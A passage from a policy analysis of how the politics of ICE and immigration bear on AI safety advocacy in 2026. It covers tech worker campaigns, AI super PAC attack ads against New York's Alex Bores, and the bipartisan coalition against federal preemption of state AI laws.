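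Altman criticised ICE by name, more directly than Amodei did in his post, in a message that leaked to the press, where the White House could read it. A month later the Pentagon signed an agreement with OpenAI on the same night it moved to blacklist Anthropic, so criticising ICE was not enough to make the administration punish a company. But Altman hadn't meant the message for the public, and Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given millions to Trump's super PAC. A nonprofit that published the same words without such a donor might be treated worse.

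The silent companies suffered no obvious harm either. *Corporate Targets for Tech Worker Activism Against ICE* (Levi, 2026) reports that by late February more than a thousand workers at Google and more than a thousand at Salesforce had signed letters asking their employers to cut ties with ICE. Levi, an organiser with the Tech Workers Coalition, named no large tech company that had dropped a contract. Levi's example of a success was Avelo, a small airline that stopped flying for ICE in January.

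Levi also wrote that similar campaigns in Trump's first term had "no effect on corporate policy" and faded once Biden took office. Executives told staff that their companies would lose all their federal business if they cancelled ICE contracts. Levi thought this argument was effective whether or not it was true, and therefore suggested targeting private contractors such as Palantir first, since a company can refuse to sell Palantir cloud services without cancelling a government contract. If campaigners take this approach, Amodei's statement that Anthropic had no ICE contracts might not satisfy them for long.

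The largest claimed cost was to OpenAI, whose chief executive had spoken about ICE. QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, began over Brockman's donation. Futurism reported that the campaign's website also mentioned ICE's use of a ChatGPT-powered recruitment tool. The organisers told the nonprofit Psst.org, in an interview titled *Raving Against the Machine*, that 4.5 million people had joined and that the campaign had directly caused more than 200,000 cancelled subscriptions. Psst.org did not verify these figures. At $20 a month each, 200,000 cancellations would cost OpenAI about $48 million a year if nobody resubscribed.

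The organisers said they would end the boycott if OpenAI's executives stopped donating to Trump and to the industry's super PACs, and if the company refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They objected to donations and contracts and did not ask for a statement on ICE. Altman's criticism of ICE did not protect the company from the boycott. A frontier-risk group has no subscribers to lose, but critics could examine its donors in the same way.

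### How the Pentagon dispute led back to ICE

In the workers' letter of February 27, groups including the Alphabet Workers Union, No Azure for Apartheid, No Tech for Apartheid and Amazon Employees for Climate Justice backed Anthropic against the Pentagon and asked three other companies to disclose their ICE contracts, Bloomberg Government reported. Employees were already pressing these companies to reveal more about what they sell to agencies involved in deportations, and Anthropic's dispute gave them another opportunity.

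Neither of Anthropic's two exceptions concerned immigration, but the workers' groups treated its stand as a reason to ask other companies about deportations. A frontier-risk group that takes a position on surveillance in general could get similar requests from its allies, and would then have to refuse them openly or move towards a position on ICE specifically. Refusing might disappoint those allies more than never raising the subject would have.

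But in another letter published that week, Google and OpenAI employees asked their leaders to keep the same limits as Anthropic on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing, and the passage that Bloomberg Government quotes does not mention immigration. The difference may depend on who organised each letter. If so, a frontier-risk group could reduce the risk by choosing its co-signatories carefully.

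A general position may also earn a group less praise than it hopes for. Nicole Van Rooijen, who runs the coalition Stop Killer Robots, called Anthropic's standards "a bare minimum of responsible conduct, not cause for celebration". She was talking about weapons, but progressive groups could easily respond the same way to a statement on surveillance that left out ICE.

### A privacy group and its own members

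A small advocacy organisation is a closer parallel to a frontier-risk group than a company is, because companies have contracts and customers to think about. Privacy Guides, a community run by volunteers and staff that teaches people to protect their data, describes itself as impartial. Its programme director, Jonah Aragon, lives in Minneapolis. In *A Message Regarding ICE in Minnesota and the USA*, published at the end of January, Aragon (2026) accused ICE of "extrajudicial killings" and of a campaign to terrorise Aragon's neighbours.

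Aragon linked this to the group's usual work. Aragon said the government was buying location data from brokers to plan raids, and that a facial recognition app called Mobile Fortify could lead agents to detain innocent people. Aragon also pointed out that Privacy Guides had criticised Democrats over the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill the group says would increase surveillance and censorship.

Members of the Privacy Guides forum disagreed about whether that was enough to keep the message non-partisan. One thought Aragon had been too cautious and wanted the group to stop calling itself impartial under a "fascist government". Another defended the message because it criticised the government's conduct without siding with a party. This member warned that privacy would instantly lose half its American audience if people came to see it as a Republican or Democratic issue.

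Further down the thread, a member who claimed to agree with the group on privacy objected to the message, writing that it "even makes me want to support a surveillance state". The member argued that most Americans saw ICE as enforcing the law, that the two deaths had no direct connection to surveillance, and that making privacy partisan "will greatly cost your mission".

Others replied that privacy is always political, because how much of it people have depends on the law. One asked whether the group should also stay silent about the Kids Online Safety Act if only one party supported it. The critic answered that a group can oppose a bill without adopting a party's tone. After other members insulted the critic personally, the critic said they were deleting their account. The thread then turned into an argument about whether the shootings had been self-defence and whether the children of immigrants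 should be citizens.

Each side had a point. ICE uses the surveillance tools that Privacy Guides exists to oppose, so avoiding the subject would leave its work incomplete. But the critic objected mainly to words such as "extrajudicial killings", which went well beyond surveillance. A message limited to Mobile Fortify and data brokers would have been harder to call partisan.

A reply that appears to be from Aragon said the group comments only on events its team has seen first-hand, which is why it had issued no statements on the wars in Ukraine or the Middle East. A frontier-risk group could adopt a similar rule based on expertise, commenting on ICE's use of AI but not on deportation policy. It would then have a consistent answer for allies who asked it to say more.

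The thread is very weak evidence that speaking out hurts an organization. Its participants were mostly anonymous and chose to take part, and the critic claimed to have no stake in American politics. One deleted account doesn't show that Privacy Guides lost donors or influence, though anyone who left without posting wouldn't appear in the thread. The thread also doesn't show how a Republican legislator would have reacted.

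### Whether frontier-risk groups faced similar pressure

There is no sign of a comparable public campaign against frontier-risk groups in early 2026. Workers addressed their letters to companies, and coverage of the letters does not name any frontier-risk group as having stayed silent. Two of ICEout.tech's three demands would make little sense for a nonprofit, which has no ICE contracts to cancel and probably can't call the president directly. Funders, staff or allied organisations may still have pressed these groups in private.

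In the illustrative model, silence lowered a bill's chance of a floor vote by 10%. The January evidence suggests that this may be too high, since even executives whom employees criticised by name suffered little visible harm. If the loss were 5%, silence would leave a bill at 0.95 of its baseline chance. A general surveillance position that recovered half the loss would leave it at almost the same level (0.975 × 1.00 × 0.97, or about 0.946), and an ICE-specific position would still leave it at 0.87. But nonprofits may lose more by staying silent than these companies did, because a progressive ally can stop working with a group without giving up anything, while an angry employee who quits gives up a salary.

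Some people who work on AI safety spoke out as individuals. Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, shared a post by Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, that called Pretti's killing "absolutely shameful". Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that speaking out could be in researchers' own interest, because it would be hard to do good research in a country where masked men execute civilians in the street. Staff at a frontier-risk group could do the same while the group stayed silent, but a Republican office would probably take personal posts by its director or lobbyists as the group's own view.

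## How ICE was used against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's frontier AI law

Unlike the AI executives who chose to criticise ICE in January 2026, Alex Bores couldn't keep the subject out of his campaign. Bores was a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who was running for Congress. That winter, opponents of his AI law paid for ads that tied him to deportations, although he wanted to abolish ICE.

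### The RAISE Act and the two networks

Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The law requires major AI developers to have safety protocols to prevent "critical harm", such as the creation of a biological weapon, and to report dangerous malfunctions and other incidents, according to Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*. It is a state-level counterpart of the frontier-risk bills in Congress.

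In November 2025 Bores learned that a super PAC called Leading the Future had chosen him as its main target. Three weeks later the group said it would spend at least $10 million against him, as Bores (2026) recalled in The Nation. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook in place of state laws. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and defends the states' right to pass their own AI laws. Its leaders are Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, the former Republican congressman. Both signed the March letter supporting Anthropic. Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, so Public First is closely tied to that frontier-risk group.

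Both networks have separate affiliates for Democratic and Republican races. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, traced their money through federal filings shortly before the November election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic |
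| Total from those donors | $125 million | $40 million |
| Democratic affiliate | Think Big, which received $20 million | Jobs and Democracy, which received $19.4 million |
| Republican affiliate | American Mission, which received $20 million | Defending Our Values, which received $8.2 million |

Public First's central organisation is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, though Anthropic disclosed its own gifts. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. The gifts could still cover other costs and leave more of the remaining donors' money for ads.

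By Sledge's count the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and $21.3 million of that was for or against Bores.

### The ICE ads

Bores was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in the middle of Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the June 23 primary was almost certain to take the seat. Voters there were likely to punish a candidate with any connection to deportations, and Bores had a possible one through Palantir. He worked there from 2014 to 2019, by the end as one of a few people leading its federal government work, and the company later built ELITE for ICE.

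Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on its first attack ad in December and $326,000 on a second in January. In the January ad, it claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations", according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). In an ad that Wright describes, the narrator said that "ICE is powered by Bores' tech." By early March the network had spent $1.95 million attacking him.

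Bores sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling the claims in the January ad false and defamatory. He said he had never worked on Palantir's contract with ICE. According to his campaign, he had also refused a government request to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract. He said he had objected internally to the ICE work and quit when Palantir decided to renew the contract without safeguards he had recommended.

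The dates complicate his account. City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) reports that ICE was already a customer when he joined, and that people had been objecting publicly for two years before he left. ICE renewed the contract in August 2019, five months after his departure, and his spokeswoman said he had expected the renewal. He had also lined up another job before leaving. Bores may well have left over ICE, but he didn't leave quickly. None of this supports Think Big's stronger claim that he built technology for deportations. Its weaker claim, made by a narrator quoted in NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*, was that "Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE", which was roughly true of his former employer.

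Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, backed the network running these ads. Josh Vlasto, who works with both Leading the Future and Think Big, told City & State that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican affiliate, not to Think Big. That may be correct, but few voters would care which of two sister committees received his money. Palantir's current executives did not donate to Leading the Future, according to a correction to Wright's article.

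Vlasto was open that the real disagreement was over AI oversight. In his statement defending the ad, he complained that Bores wanted to "hand AI oversight to Albany bureaucrats" to please his "doomer supporters". That would have been an odd message for an ad, given that 80% of Americans in a Gallup survey cited by Wright wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down.

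Bores's opposition to ICE also got him into trouble with the administration. He had called for the impeachment of Kristi Noem, then head of ICE's parent agency, the Department of Homeland Security, and said she bore responsibility for the killing of Renee Good. Noem suggested that his comments incited people to "take action and perpetuate violence". In the same month, the AI industry was attacking him for supposedly helping ICE.

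Some of the criticism came from the left. The president of Arc of Justice, a civil rights nonprofit, objected to sending people to Washington whose careers were "deeply embedded" in the machinery behind ICE. He did not answer when City & State asked whether he was working with a rival candidate or PAC.

### How his supporters answered

Public First's Democratic affiliate, Jobs and Democracy, responded with its own ad about ICE. The narrator, quoted by NBC News, said that the "right-wing billionaires" trying to buy the seat also "prop up ICE raids on our community". Carson, who is president of a frontier-risk group, helps lead a network that has criticised immigration enforcement on air. The ad is sharper in tone than Steinhauser's article on surveillance, but it was about raids and contained no demands about data or contracts.

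Other ads dealt with AI more directly. Wieder's *'I got crushed'* describes one that presented Bores as a computer engineer who had seen the dangers of unregulated AI and written a law to deal with them. In another, Fortune (2026) reported, a robotic voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC built to destroy him. A progressive super PAC joined in, and The American Prospect reported that it aimed to turn the volume of Leading the Future's ads "from an asset to a liability".

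Estimates of the total spent for Bores vary with the groups included. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives roughly $13 million for Public First's network, while Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives $19 million for all the pro-safety super PACs. One of the smaller groups, Dream NYC, got most of its money from two people who work on AI safety, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against Bores, well below either estimate for his allies.

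By June, Think Big's ads had moved on from ICE. One described Bores as "bought and sold" by corporate interests. Others brought up Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto fraudster, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 to support Bores in 2022. Perhaps the ICE ads hadn't worked, or perhaps ICE had faded from the news since the Minneapolis shootings. Published totals don't separate the ICE ads from the later ones, so it is unclear how much of the $8 million paid for the ICE ads.

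### Whether the ads cost him the seat

Micah Lasher, an Assembly member from the West Side, won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, came third, and George Conway, a former Republican and critic of Trump, came fifth.

| Poll or result | Lasher | Bores | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
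| Public First poll, March | 19% | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Leading the Future poll, March | 6% | 11% | 23% | 13% |
| Conway campaign poll, March | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% |
| AARP poll, June, voters aged 50 and over | 32% | 21% | 9% | 13% |
| Primary result, June 23 | 39% | 35% | 11% | 6% |

The March figures come from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* and GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026), and the June poll is from AARP, the organisation for older Americans. The three March polls all came from groups with a stake in the race, and their figures for Bores differ by up to nine points. They were published after most of the known spending on ICE ads. Without a reliable poll from before the first ad, they can't show how many supporters Bores lost because of the ads.

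Bores's support then rose from somewhere between 11% and 20% in March to 35% on election day, so it didn't collapse. But many undecided voters were choosing a candidate in those months, and he might have won more of them without the ads. If two in every hundred voters had chosen Bores instead of Lasher, the race would have been about level, and an effect that small might not show up in polls like these.

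Precinct results would probably not settle the question either. Think Big advertised to the whole district, so no part of it could serve as a comparison. Differences between precincts would mainly reflect which side of Central Park voters lived on. Lasher represents the West Side and Bores the East Side, and the West Side has won recent contests between the two sides, according to West Side Spirit's *Will NY-12’s Democratic Primary Be Another Battle* (2026).

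Lasher had other advantages. Nadler, who had once employed him, and Hochul both endorsed him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who had also employed him, funded a super PAC that spent $10 million supporting Lasher. Rogelberg reports that observers expected Lasher to win.

Lasher was also close to Bores on both issues in the ads. He had travelled to Minneapolis in January to protest against ICE, and after the primary he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Voters who cared about either issue had little reason to prefer one candidate over the other. AI was also not a priority for most voters. In a national survey by Blue Rose Research, it ranked 29th out of 39 issues, even after rising faster than any other.

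Leicht's essay on political spending by AI safety donors, *The Flood*, concludes that "No one has a very compelling story to tell about what happened." That seems right. The campaign against Bores is good evidence that an industry group will use ICE against the sponsor of a frontier AI law, but his defeat is only weak evidence that the tactic works.

### The same attack in other Democratic primaries

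Bores's years at Palantir made him an unusually easy target, but in Illinois a much weaker connection was enough to make a candidate a target. According to AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot*, ICE came up in 51% of all broadcast ad airings aimed at the state's Democratic Senate primary in March, and in 60% during the last month. The figure for the state's congressional primaries was 43%.

Three candidates in the Senate race, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Robin Kelly and the eventual winner, Juliana Stratton, ran ads calling for ICE's abolition. Since the candidates did not differ on policy, outside groups focused on campaign money instead. A super PAC supporting Stratton attacked Krishnamoorthi for taking donations from an ICE contractor while voting to fund the agency. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, then accused that group of taking money from an ICE contractor too.

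The donations at issue could be small. In a debate, Stratton had criticised Krishnamoorthi over donations from Palantir's chief technology officer, which Wright puts at just over $29,000 since 2015. Krishnamoorthi replied that he had given the money to migrant rights groups. Two Colorado Democrats, Senator John Hickenlooper and Representative Jason Crow, promised to give away similar amounts after a newspaper asked about their donations from Palantir employees.

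Brad Lander, a former New York City comptroller, was running for Congress in the district next to Bores's. A super PAC attacked him for keeping the city invested in "ICE-linked Palantir", though he had never worked for the company or taken its money.

Fairshake, which Sledge describes as the model for the AI networks, is the closest parallel to Leading the Future. Fairshake exists to protect the crypto industry from regulation it dislikes, but in Illinois it ran ads about ICE because Democratic voters cared about the issue.

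### What the networks told Republican voters

By late March, 15% of Democratic advertisers' broadcast airings nationwide had mentioned ICE, compared with 3% of Republican advertisers' airings. The Republican ads that mentioned ICE praised the agency. Andy Barr, a Senate candidate in Kentucky, said "I love ICE" in an ad that aired more than 500 times.

Both AI networks changed their message to suit the party. Think Big ran an online ad for a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". Koltai found that Public First's affiliates also ran ads that seemed to support or criticise Trump depending on the audience.

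Public First's Democratic affiliate spent about $1.6 million on a campaign for Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina that presented her as fighting immigration raids and holding Trump to account. Its Republican affiliate, Defending Our Values, spent almost $480,000 on Carlos De La Cruz and about $234,000 on Alex Mealer before the March primaries in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune.

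The network's contradictory messages about Trump are therefore well documented, but any contradiction over ICE is not. Coverage of Defending Our Values' campaigns in Texas mentions no praise for ICE or deportations, although it quotes few of the ads at length. An ad celebrating a candidate's loyalty to Trump may imply support for his immigration policy, but that falls short of praising ICE to one party while condemning it to the other.

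Celeste Maloy is the Utah Republican behind the SAFE AI Act. Wieder reported in June that a super PAC backed by Anthropic had spent more than $950,000 supporting her, and that an ad for her quoted Trump saying she "will never let you down". Months earlier, the same network's Democratic affiliate had condemned people who "prop up ICE raids". The Manhattan ad doesn't seem to have put Maloy off AI safety, since she still went ahead with her bill in November.

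This is only weak evidence that Republicans tolerate such criticism. Maloy may never have heard of an ad that aired in Manhattan, and nearly a million dollars in support gave her a reason to overlook it. The separate affiliates probably helped too, since a Republican candidate sees the name Defending Our Values rather than Jobs and Democracy. A nonprofit that publishes everything under one name can't separate its audiences this way.

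### Why silence gives little protection

Most voters want AI regulated, so attacking a candidate for supporting safety rules could win that candidate votes. Opponents of regulation therefore pick another issue that primary voters feel strongly about and look for a connection to it in the candidate's past, such as a former employer, a donor or an investment. The candidate's own position on the issue hardly matters. Think Big ran the ads even though Bores had called for ICE's abolition.

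Frontier-risk groups depend on legislators who have to win elections, and opponents could attack those legislators over a group's funding. Public First's largest known donor, Anthropic, has worked with Palantir, and that might be enough for an attack ad in a Democratic primary. The connection would remain even if the group said nothing about ICE.

Speaking out may still help to answer such an attack. Bores could say that he had quit Palantir and wanted ICE abolished, while someone with no record on the subject would have had less to cite. In the illustrative model, if such attacks lower a bill's chances by 5% whatever a group has said, the result for silence falls from 0.90 to about 0.855 and the result for an ICE-specific position falls from 0.87 to about 0.83, so silence still scores higher. If having spoken out halves the damage, the result for an ICE-specific position is about 0.85, almost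 level with silence.

Nobody knows how often this will happen. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that another battle like the one in Manhattan was hard to foresee, but he also thought the networks spend partly to send a signal to other politicians. The industry became more cautious after the primaries, and only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general election races, Sledge found. But Leading the Future still had just over $20 million at the end of the cycle, Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. That is more than twice what it spent on Bores.

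The same method would work in reverse in a Republican primary, where attackers could use a group's own words, such as a call to defund ICE, to make the connection. Coverage of the AI networks' Republican ads includes no attack of this kind. The closest example is the immigration ad against Thomas Massie, which was unrelated to AI and which Michigan Public attributed to a group called MAGA KY PAC.

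## The left-right coalition against federal preemption of state AI laws

Public First could give each party a different message because it worked through separate affiliates. Advocacy groups can do something similar if they keep their own names and cooperate only on a shared demand. Since 2025, progressive organisations that fight ICE and Trump supporters who want mass deportations have both campaigned against preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Several frontier-risk groups belong to that coalition, and most of them have said little about immigration.

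### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to the One Big Beautiful Bill, which also contained ICE's extra $75 billion. The right-leaning R Street Institute had proposed it a year earlier, and Ted Cruz took it up in the Senate. To satisfy the rules for budget bills, he tied it to broadband and AI grants, so states that regulated AI would lose money. Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the moratorium, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called it the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta.

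The moratorium's opponents had little else in common. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) lists state officials from both parties, conservative pundits, religious organisations, unions and more than 100 consumer and children's groups. More than 60,000 people signed a petition that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran with Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and others, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025).

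Seventeen Republican governors also wrote to congressional leaders. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that they supported the bill as a whole and objected only to the moratorium. The Democrats who opposed the moratorium also opposed the rest of the bill, so the two groups worked to remove the same clause while disagreeing about the bill's funding for ICE.

Two days before the vote, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had led her party's opposition, agreed to a compromise with Cruz. It shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and performers' likenesses. That night LawAI, a legal research group, wrote an analysis showing that the exemptions might not work, and advocacy groups passed it to Senate leaders.

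The next morning Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, urged the audience of Bannon's show to call the Senate. Davis told Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. He also lobbied Trump's staff against the deal, and Trump stayed silent. Blackburn withdrew from the compromise and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in sponsoring an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1.

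The coalition was weaker than the margin suggests. Nguyen reports that the Senate was evenly split once Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had joined the Democrats, and that Susan Collins of Maine then broke the tie. Most other Republicans, including Cruz, changed sides only when the moratorium was already lost. The coalition needed four Republicans to reach a simple majority. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, so a frontier-risk bill will also need four Republicans, but to reach the 60 votes required for cloture.

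People disagree about who won those four over. Republican staffers and lobbyists credited Bannon and Davis, and so did Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a frontier-risk group. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her to drop the compromise. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* suggests she might have stuck with the compromise if not for the work of ARI, LawAI and Encode, another AI safety group. In any case, LawAI's lawyers and Bannon's listeners had to agree only on the clause.

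### What the members left out

Each member of the coalition could oppose the moratorium for its own reasons. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, the research institute Data & Society defends state rules on discriminatory algorithms, while the conservative Institute for Family Studies defends laws against pornographic deepfakes. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, reports that a poll by the Institute for Family Studies found Trump voters opposed the moratorium by more than 20 percentage points.

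No published document records a decision to avoid immigration. The members had little need to make one, since the moratorium did not concern deportations. But immigration already divided the right. Woolf describes how visas for skilled foreign workers had set Trump's populist supporters against Elon Musk and Sacks. Some of these supporters' distrust of the AI industry therefore came from their opposition to immigration, and a statement on immigrants' rights might have put off the people who were phoning the Senate.

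Catastrophic risk was mostly missing as well. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, found that the opposition had "essentially nothing to do with the things I worry most about". Transformer thought the Senate would probably have passed a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks, such as SB 1047. Blackburn's compromise supports that view, because she was willing to accept a ban as long as she believed it spared protections for children and musicians. Frontier-risk groups had helped defeat the moratorium by talking about other people's concerns, and it wasn't clear that those people would support theirs in return.

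### From the executive order to the ads against Trahan

A second push for preemption, in November 2025, met the same mix of opponents. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan advocacy group, described them to NBC News as "people who disagree on almost everything else" (*From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*).

In December Trump bypassed Congress with an executive order. It directed Sacks and Kratsios to recommend a federal law overriding state laws that conflict with the administration's policy, and it set up a Justice Department task force to sue states. Lobbying senators could not stop an executive order, so more of the work of opposing preemption fell to lawyers and to groups such as EPIC, a privacy organisation that also campaigns for limits on government surveillance. EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since then,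 arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The next proposal, the Great American AI Act, was harder for frontier-risk groups to reject because it would have made the largest developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published it as a draft on June 4, 2026. Roll Call reported that catastrophic risks were those of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage, and that violations could cost a company $1 million a day. In return, the draft would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use the models.

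Opponents had begun campaigning before they saw the text. In a May 21 letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), 47 organisations urged Trahan to withdraw from the talks. The signatories included Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, Greenpeace USA, parents' groups and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. ARI ran a petition with Public Citizen, Demand Progress, Encode and Massachusetts chapters of Indivisible, then launched ads in Trahan's district on June 1.

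MASSterList's *Keller on states’ rights and a bizarre AI battle* describes the two ads. One cuts from civil rights marches of the 1960s to warnings about discrimination by AI at work. It says that "AI oligarchs want to roll back civil rights" and that Trahan "is taking their side". The other plays "Amazing Grace" over headlines that link chatbots to suicide and a school shooting. Neither ad seems to mention catastrophic risk. ARI's partners at the Tech Oversight Project came closest to raising it with their *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026), which reported that voters in the district opposed weakening existing laws on catastrophic AI risk.

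The MASSterList column called the ads "character assassination" and suggested they would only alienate an ally or warn others against working with Republicans. Trahan said her draft turned the toughest state laws into a national standard and invited the states to help enforce it. That same week, she was backing transparency rules that Brad Carson, ARI's president, had helped develop.

Carson accepted that the draft would leave many state rules in place, but argued that it turned a minimum standard into a maximum one while the technology was changing quickly. He said state legislators had protected people for two decades while Congress stalled, and that restricting them would be a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but told Roll Call that a national standard should protect at least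 as much as it preempts.

Their position also had Republican support. ARI helped organise a letter against the preemption clause from 203 state legislators in 42 states, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Senator Michael Moore's office. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that 98 of the legislators were Republicans.

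### Why a blocking coalition struggles to agree on a bill

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had predicted this kind of trouble in autumn 2025. His *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* argued that a broad moratorium is easy to oppose because it blocks everyone's favourite law. But a more specific bill can divide the coalition. A union that worries about jobs gains little from testing AI models for biological weapons risks, and has no reason to give up state labour protections in exchange for it. If the industry offers to let a child safety bill through once its sponsors drop a clause on frontier models, coalition members with other priorities will probably accept.

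Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made a similar point after the 2025 vote. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," she said in the institute's *Why the AI Moratorium’s Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*.

Leicht wanted safety advocates to accept broad preemption and the industry to accept strong federal rules on frontier models in return. Leicht writes in *A Coalition For The Future* that many people on both sides privately liked the idea, but that each side suspected the other of bad faith. Safety groups also risked their standing with existing allies if they negotiated and the deal collapsed.

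Leicht liked the Trahan–Obernolte draft and thought the ads against Trahan would frighten other legislators away from compromises on AI safety. But he accepted that the coalition had a rational strategy, since it expected public concern about AI to keep growing and each deal it blocked to lead to a better one. Events since then have partly supported that strategy, though it hasn't yet produced a law. The SAFE AI Act, outlined in November, would leave room for stronger state laws, and Democrats will control both chambers of Congress.

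His remedy is many more AI safety organisations, with different funders and political allies. A candidate on the right might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety, unless that donor has roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist might want to hear about the risks, but not from anyone tied to an AI company. Separate organisations could make the case to each of them, and a dispute over one organisation's other views would be less likely to damage the rest.

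He admits this has drawbacks. The organisations would sometimes attack one another, and donors would have to let experienced operatives choose their own tactics. There is also a case for concentration, because Democrats will lead on technology regulation and can't easily win without unions and child safety groups. The midterms have strengthened that case.

### Evidence on diverse coalitions

Congressional committees seem to favour bills with varied supporters. Geoffrey Lorenz, a political scientist at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, studied interest groups' positions on more than 4,700 bills from 2005 to 2014. For each bill, he counted the distinct industries and causes among the supporters and subtracted the number among the opponents. Three drug companies count as one interest, while an insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group count as three.

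Bills backed by more diverse coalitions were more likely to get committee consideration, according to LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. Campaign contributions from the interests involved made no clear difference, and coalitions that were large but not diverse tended to do worse. Diversity mattered more when the president's party did not control all of Congress, as will be the case from January.

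Each additional interest has a small effect. *Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz 2017), the dissertation that contains an earlier version of the study, reports a coefficient of 0.033, which means that one more interest raises the odds of consideration by about 3%. If a bill has a 10% chance of being considered, ten more interests would raise that chance to about 13%. If an ICE-specific position drove three conservative causes out of the coalition, the chance would fall to about 9%.

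Those figures describe a correlation. Lorenz adjusted for factors such as the sponsor's party and the number of groups lobbying, but groups may still be drawn to bills that already have good prospects. His measure also ignores partisanship, so a coalition of ten progressive causes can score as well as one with five causes from each side. It therefore can't show how much a frontier-risk bill would gain from conservative supporters.

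In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2021) examined nearly 350 proposed federal rules and found that agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions with varied types of organisation, but did not favour those from bipartisan coalitions. Senators may care more about bipartisanship than regulators do, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and agency rules don't.

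The benefits of diversity also depend on how much attention an issue gets. Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, analysed 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in five European countries. Diverse coalitions did better than others on issues that drew many advocates, and worse on obscure ones. If American legislators respond in the same way, a broad coalition is probably worth the trouble of holding together, because many groups now lobby on AI regulation.

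### Whether Republicans would tell two groups apart

Leicht's remedy could also apply to ICE, though he doesn't discuss the agency. One frontier-risk group could call for audits of ELITE while another, with conservative staff, said nothing about ICE and kept its access to Hawley and Nathaniel Moran. The anti-preemption coalition already works a little like this. Public Citizen sued over ICE's access to tax records and ran petitions with ARI, and no Republican seems to have blamed ARI for the lawsuit. But Public Citizen is an old consumer group with its own reputation, and two AI safety groups with the same donors would be much easier to confuse with each other.

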